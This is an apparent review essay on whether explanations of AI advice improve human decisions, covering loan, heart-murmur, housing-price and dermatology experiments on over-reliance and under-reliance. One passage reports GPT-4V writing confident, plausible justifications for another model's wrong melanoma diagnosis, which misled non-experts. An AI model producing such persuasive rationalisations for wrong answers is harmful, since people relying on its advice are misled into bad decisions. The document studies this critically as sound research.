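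In one of the paper's two examples, a person oversees an AI system and has to step in when it makes a mistake. That person needs explanations that preserve the order of causes and effects, but most current methods don't represent causes. Most of the requirements also rely on feature attribution, while methods based on human concepts are better at showing people what to do. A team that had written only "explainable" in its specification might have discovered this conflict only after building the system.

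The procedure resembles the template but is more detailed, and it has a similar limit. Experts decide which goals depend on which, and the paper acknowledges that other experts could reach a different structure and that no large-scale study has tested the approach. Even within the paper, resilience is a way to prevent harm in the oversight example and something for an auditor to find out about in the other example. Two banks that followed the procedure could compare their reasoning but could easily end up with different explanations.

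### Whether frameworks change what teams build

Designers can choose from many frameworks for human-centred explainable AI. Reviewers gathered 73 papers on these frameworks and wrote questions to help designers pick one for each stage of their work. They also identified gaps in how researchers develop and evaluate the frameworks.

There is little sign that a common body of guidance is forming. Hughes and colleagues found that 19 of their 35 papers drew principles from new user studies, often without comparing those principles with earlier ones. For example, Gu and others recommended traceable explanations without citing Sokol and Flach, who had already recommended them. Some principles therefore have independent support, but researchers don't always seem to consult existing guidance. Some survey respondents chose methods for convenience or popularity, which gives no reason to think that developers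 consult guidance more than researchers do.

No published study appears to have compared teams that used a framework with similar teams that did not. Wang and colleagues built their clinical tool themselves, so their co-design study doesn't show what other teams would do with the framework. Hughes and colleagues suggest that case studies may be needed to show the value of a method for applying their ten characteristics. Case studies could show whether designers understand a framework and where they get stuck, but not what the same designers would have built without it.

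A proper comparison would give several teams the same model, intended users and amount of time, and give half of the teams the framework. The researchers would have to measure how much the designs resemble each other separately from how well users understand the system or carry out their task. A framework could make every team produce the same poor letter, or lead teams to different letters that all work better than before. The study would need many teams, since with only three or four on each side, one gifted designer could decide the outcome.

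## Do explanations designed on theories of reasoning improve decisions?

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them. At first the officer sees only the advice. The bank then adds an explanation, and the officer agrees with the system more often:

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees when the AI is right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 |
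| Officer agrees when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 16 |
| Overall agreement | 72% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

The officer can only approve or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The explanation raised agreement with the AI by 16 percentage points, and the officer might well report more trust in the system. But the number of correct decisions didn't change, because the officer followed good advice in eight more cases and bad advice in eight more. Always following the AI would have produced 80 correct decisions.

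Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The explanation reduced under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) from 20% to 10% but raised over-reliance (following wrong advice) from 40% to 80%.

### What a fair test needs

If researchers had tested this explanation only on the 80 cases where the AI was right, they would have seen accuracy rise from 80% to 90% and reported a success. A fair test therefore needs to include cases where the AI is wrong and report results separately for right and wrong advice. Readers can then estimate the effect for a system with a different error rate. If the officer still responded to right and wrong advice in the same way, the explanation would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points with an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases, and lower it by 15 points with one that was wrong in half of them.

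The test also needs three comparison groups. One group should work without AI, to show whether AI advice with explanations improves decisions at all. A second should get the advice without an explanation, to show whether explaining adds anything. A third should get the advice with a standard explanation, such as a feature attribution, because otherwise a design based on a theory of reasoning may seem to work when any explanation would have done the same.

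Accuracy and reliance are the obvious outcomes to measure. Learning matters too, because an officer who decides well with the AI may decide poorly when it is down. Researchers can test learning by taking the AI away. Reported trust can't replace any of these measures, and neither can success at guessing the AI's answer, which Yang and colleagues measured in their heat-map experiment.

Few papers test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh et al., 2025) found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a higher share, 11%, but they looked only at leading conferences and papers mainly about explainability. Suh and colleagues may also have missed some human studies because they relied on search terms to find papers that might contain them.

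### How ordinary explanations perform

Explanations have a modest record of improving decisions, and designs based on human reasoning have to do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see how it worked. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, a measure called simulatability. However, they did not follow its advice significantly more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

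Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but, like the loan officer, worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference.

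That result is an average over many kinds of explanation, most of them not designed around a theory of reasoning. It also comes partly from comparing experiments that differ in more than their explanations. A better design could still work, but the result gives no reason to assume that one will.

### Heart murmurs and tones of voice

Brian Lim, who worked on the framework by Wang and colleagues, has since built systems based on two accounts of human thinking. In *Diagrammatization*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) wanted an AI to perform abduction itself, by forming several hypotheses and testing them. They applied this to heart murmurs, the extra sounds that faulty valves make. Doctors learn to associate each fault with the shape of the murmur's loudness over time. In aortic stenosis, for example, the murmur gets louder and then softer, while in mitral regurgitation it stays level.

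Their program, DiagramNet, finds the murmur in a recording and fits the typical shape for each possible diagnosis to it. It then compares how well the shapes fit. It also checks when in the heartbeat the murmur occurs, because the shape for mitral stenosis is flexible enough to fit the murmurs of another disease. The program combines the result with a neural network's initial prediction, and draws the chosen shape over the recording as its explanation. It diagnosed recordings more accurately than the ordinary networks that the researchers built for comparison.

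There is much less evidence about people. Seven medical students worked through 40 cases while thinking aloud. They saw the AI's diagnosis and then one of three explanations: a murmur diagram, a heat map of the sound's frequencies over time, or a simpler display of the important moments. They trusted the AI in 12 of the 14 cases with diagrams, 5 of the 13 with heat maps, and 8 of the 13 with the simpler display. Six of the seven students found the diagrams the most convincing.

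In the cases with diagrams, the number of correct diagnoses rose from 8 to 12 after the students saw the AI's diagnosis. They gave their second answer before seeing any explanation, so the diagrams can't have caused the improvement. One student said of the diagram, "I can understand this without having to think." That is convenient when the AI is right, but it was right in every case, so the study can't show what would happen if the program drew an equally clear diagram for a wrong diagnosis.

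In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) designed explanations around a psychological account of perception in three stages: people select part of what they sense, organise it into cues, and interpret the cues by comparing them with what they know. They tested an explanation for each stage in a controlled experiment on recognising emotions in speech. A heat map marked the important moments in a recording. Verbal cues described differences in qualities such as loudness, pitch and speaking rate. For the last stage, people could hear the same actor speak the same sentence with other emotions.

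The researchers recruited 175 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and excluded 14 who never played a recording. Each participant saw one of four combinations of explanations, or none, and chose among eight emotions without seeing the AI's answer. The outcome was how much confidence they placed in the correct emotion:

| Explanation | Effect compared with none |
|---|---|
| Heat map | No significant improvement |
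| Other recordings | Improvement, but short of the researchers' strict threshold |
| Other recordings and cues | Significant improvement |
| All three | No significant improvement |

Participants generally rated the explanations as helpful, including the full set, which didn't significantly improve their answers.

The successful explanation may have worked for a reason unrelated to AI. Zhang and Lim had planned to synthesise the other recordings, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 31% of the synthetic ones, so they used real recordings by the same actor instead. A participant could play these and choose the closest match, as one said they did. This would help with the task even if there were no model to explain. As in the murmur study, the researchers included only cases where the AI was right, so they couldn't measure over-reliance.

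### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to change when people get the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to stop people from quickly accepting a recommendation. One version makes people wait for the AI's answer, and another shows it only on request. Both significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation next to the recommendation. But what people liked conflicted with what helped them, since their trust and preferences didn't match their performance.

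Over-reliance fell, but Kornowicz (2024) notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that overall performance in that experiment was no better than with ordinary explanations. This can happen if people who have learned to doubt the AI also reject some of its good advice. In the loan example, an officer who overruled the system in eight more cases where it was wrong and eight more where it was right would be as accurate as before.

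People who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more than others. A bank that used such a measure might therefore give the most help to its most reflective loan officers, even though the others are more likely to need it.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation but changed the explanation. They predict which answer a person would probably give and explain how the AI's choice differs from it. This follows Miller's advice to find out which alternative the user has in mind. If the lender's officers tend to approve anyone in the top income band, the system might explain, "A top-band income makes up for one missed payment only if the applicant has been in the job for at least a year." An ordinary explanation would list the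 reasons for refusal without correcting the officers' mistaken rule.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide independently, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Their decisions were no less accurate. This is one of the more encouraging results for design based on human reasoning, because the experiment compared contrastive explanations with another kind of explanation and found an improvement in a skill. A study that measured only accuracy with the AI might have missed this improvement.

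### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. When a system starts with a recommendation, people are left to accept or reject it, and the explanation justifies an answer they haven't worked out for themselves. Miller proposes that the system instead rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, then give evidence for and against any hypothesis the user chooses to examine. For the refused applicant, an officer considering approval would see the top-band income as evidence for it, and the missed payment and short time in the job as evidence against it.

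Like Miller, Lim and colleagues cite Peirce's account of abduction, but their murmur program has the AI form and test the hypotheses, so that the user "simply acknowledges" the result. Miller leaves that work to the user and has the AI supply the evidence. The same theory of reasoning can therefore lead to opposite designs, and only experiments can show which is better for a given task.

Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested a version of Miller's proposal that uses a measure called weight of evidence:

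weight = log [probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false]

Suppose 60% of expensive houses have an excellent kitchen, compared with 20% of other houses. The kitchen's weight for the hypothesis "expensive" is then log 3, or about 1.1. A finding more common in cheaper houses has a negative weight. If the findings are independent under each hypothesis, their weights can be added.

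In the experiment, 302 people without special expertise judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without learning which answer it supported. The third saw evidence for and against all three price ranges but no recommendation.

Participants divided their confidence among the price ranges, and the researchers scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better:

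| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People shown evidence for every option had significantly better scores than either of the other groups, and all three groups took about the same time. The comparison also separates the effects of two parts of Miller's idea. Hiding the recommendation seems to have reduced over-reliance, since over-reliance fell by about the same amount in both groups that didn't see one. Linking the evidence to hypotheses prevented much of the under-reliance that appeared when people couldn't tell which answer the evidence supported.

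The advantage depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every option reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points, but also reduced agreement with right ones by about 7. The AI in the experiment was right only half the time. With an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, and the same agreement rates, people would make fewer correct choices with the evidence than with the recommendation, even if they chose the right answer every time they avoided a wrong one. The experiment had no group without AI, so the results don't show that any of the three displays helped.

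The evidence itself can mislead. In a follow-up, 95 participants explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every option used the model's evidence more often than the others, and some noticed when two price ranges had similar support. But for one house whose correct price range was high, all the evidence pointed to medium, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

Kornowicz got a less favourable result in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. They saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of the 20 people from whom the four were drawn. There were five groups, including one without AI:

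| Group | Brier score | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The evaluative group had the worst average, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups that were shown evidence took significantly longer than people who had no AI or saw only a recommendation.

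Many participants barely used the evidence, although 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened it in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the person's characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Removing the recommendation didn't make people think harder about the case. They seem to have relied on the AI's evidence in place of some of their own thinking, which is close to the habit Miller wanted to prevent.

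Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz made people ask for it. Le's house task had three possible answers, while Kornowicz's task had two. With only two answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so listing pros and cons gives much the same information as an ordinary feature attribution. Miller's proposal should help most when people have several plausible hypotheses to compare, such as a doctor with four possible diagnoses, and Kornowicz suggests testing such cases. Kornowicz's study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

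Other work supports parts of the idea. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Cresswell and others in which showing people a short list of the most likely labels improved their accuracy at classifying images. In another, by Gajos and Mamykina, people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. Le and colleagues found no benefit from evidence alone. They suggest that Gajos and Mamykina's explanations were easier to connect to an answer.

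### Explanations written by language models

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the newest large trial, tests a paragraph of fluent text, the kind of explanation people now see most often. It compares this with three alternatives: the AI's prediction and confidence alone, a heat map, and similar images with the same diagnosis. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title.

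In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. It raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether its advice was right:

| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
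|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In the loan example, each more persuasive explanation increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. People made the best decisions overall with the language model's text because the AI was right in five cases out of six. If they reacted in the same way to an AI that was wrong more than about 42% of the time, they would do better with the prediction alone. The overall differences between the four explanations were not statistically significant, but wrong advice did significantly more harm with the language model's text than with the prediction alone.

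GPT-4V, which wrote the text, had to justify another model's prediction and gave reasons even when that prediction was wrong. In one case, the other model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The explanation wrongly treated the mole's unusual features as signs of melanoma, for example by stating that its two halves didn't match. According to Xu and colleagues, such an explanation can seem plausible to people without medical training. Participants were also poor judges of explanation quality. When the prediction was right, text that dermatologists had rated as poor helped participants more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might do less harm.

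In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the language model's text, although a difference of this size could be due to chance. However, doctors who read the text were better at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

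Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu tells Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but another, simpler explanation is that the doctors had very little accuracy to lose, since they were right about only one case in nine. A doctor could replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one without changing the score.

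To address the difference in difficulty, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same task and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the doctors. They called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But this measure also depends on skill, because someone who ignored the wrong advice and made a different mistake would count as deferential. A better measure would be how often people switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

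Xu and colleagues also tested the advice to let people form a hypothesis before they see the AI's. Half of the participants diagnosed each image first and then saw the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Seeing the AI's answer first tended to increase the share of deferential participants. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among doctors who read the language model's text, but each of the eight groups had only about 19 doctors, so this is a difference of roughly four people. The result agrees with earlier findings that a suggested diagnosis can mislead doctors, but it is weak evidence that changing the order improves final decisions.

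Explanations can also help specialists. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, built an AI that explains its diagnoses using the features dermatologists look for and marks where they appear. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's prediction alone, and later diagnosed the same images with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

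The explanations always came second, so some of this gain may come from seeing the images again. Researchers could rule this out by reversing the order for half the dermatologists. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. The newer study is more useful because it measures whether the diagnoses were right.

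### A working design and a correct theory

A design can succeed even if the theory behind it is wrong. To test the theory, researchers have to change only the ingredient that it says matters, and keep everything else the same. The experiments come close to this to very different degrees:

| Study | Ingredient from the theory | Closest comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | The AI forms and tests hypotheses | Heat maps, which differ in many ways | More trust in the diagrams |
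| Zhang and Lim | Cues that organise what people hear | The same recordings without cues | Only the version with cues clearly beat no explanation |
| Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues | Contrast with the person's likely answer | One-sided explanations | Better independent decisions |
| Le and colleagues | Evidence linked to each hypothesis | Evidence with no answer attached | Better Brier scores and less under-reliance |
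| Kornowicz | The user chooses which evidence to see | The same evidence shown automatically | No significant difference in accuracy |

The murmur study provides the least support for its theory. The diagrams may have outperformed the other explanations because they came from an AI that reasons by abduction, or because medical students learn those shapes at university. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these possibilities. A network could predict the diagnosis in the usual way and draw the matching shape afterwards. If students trusted that drawing just as much, abduction would not explain their trust. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, since dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues did slightly better with explanations in their own terms from an AI that wasn't designed to imitate abduction.

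The results for the perceptual design partly contradict the theory. If people select, organise and interpret in turn, help with all three stages should work at least as well as help with two, but adding the heat map removed the clear benefit. The heat map may have been poor, or three explanations may have been too many. The evidence for the cues is also weaker than it looks. One version reached statistical significance and the other narrowly missed it, but that doesn't show that the first is better.

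The experiment on contrastive explanations is a closer test because both groups received explanations of the same AI's choices, but it does not show why the contrast helped. People may have learned more because the explanation addressed their own reasoning, as the theory predicts, or because comparing two answers gave them more facts about the task. Researchers could test this by adding a group whose explanations contrast the AI's choice with an answer that hardly anybody would give. If that group learned just as much, designers would not need to anticipate the user's answer.

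People who like to think benefited more from cognitive forcing, which is some evidence that it works by making people think analytically. A simpler explanation, that delaying or hiding advice just reduces its influence, doesn't predict this difference, but it might still explain why over-reliance fell among everyone else.

### From crowd workers to professionals

Most of the better-controlled evidence comes from people recruited online, who judge houses, incomes or voices for small payments. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them, which is enough to compare several designs. Lim and colleagues could recruit only seven medical students, and the study of the intensive-care tool had 14 clinicians and no comparison group. Researchers therefore tend to know less about people making decisions with substantial stakes, for whom these designs matter more. Miller intended evaluative AI for such decisions.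 Kornowicz names the reliance on laypeople as a limitation, as do Le and colleagues.

Laypeople and experts differ mainly in their knowledge of the task, which Chen and colleagues argue people need before an explanation can help them outperform the AI. A crowd worker who looks at a heat map of a mole knows little to check it against. A dermatologist can judge whether the heat map makes sense, and may benefit from an explanation that did not help the crowd worker. A failure among laypeople is therefore weak evidence that a design will fail with experts.

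Successes may not carry over to professionals either. Contrastive explanations might help a loan officer with 20 years of experience less, because experienced people have less to learn and their mistakes are harder to predict. Professionals also have many more cases and less time for each, so a measure that makes them wait could irritate them until they learn to click through it. But they are accountable for their decisions, which may give them a reason to open the evidence that over a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group skipped at least once.

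Designers also cannot assume that expertise will protect people from bad advice. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI errors misled medical experts, and their own evidence that experts resist bad advice comes from a task on which accuracy was already low, so the advice could not reduce it much. In both of their experiments, the participants who deferred most to the AI were those who had done worst without it. Professions also include people who do poorly without help, and a new loan officer may react to a fluent explanation more like the public than like the doctors in these experiments.

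The more general lessons from online studies are safer to apply. An explanation can increase agreement without improving accuracy, and people are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. To estimate the size of an effect, a bank would have to test its own officers on past applications with known outcomes, including enough of the AI's mistakes to measure over-reliance. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a random sample of 40 applications contains only about four mistakes, so the bank should add more cases where the AI was wrong and weight the results to match the error rate its officers will face.
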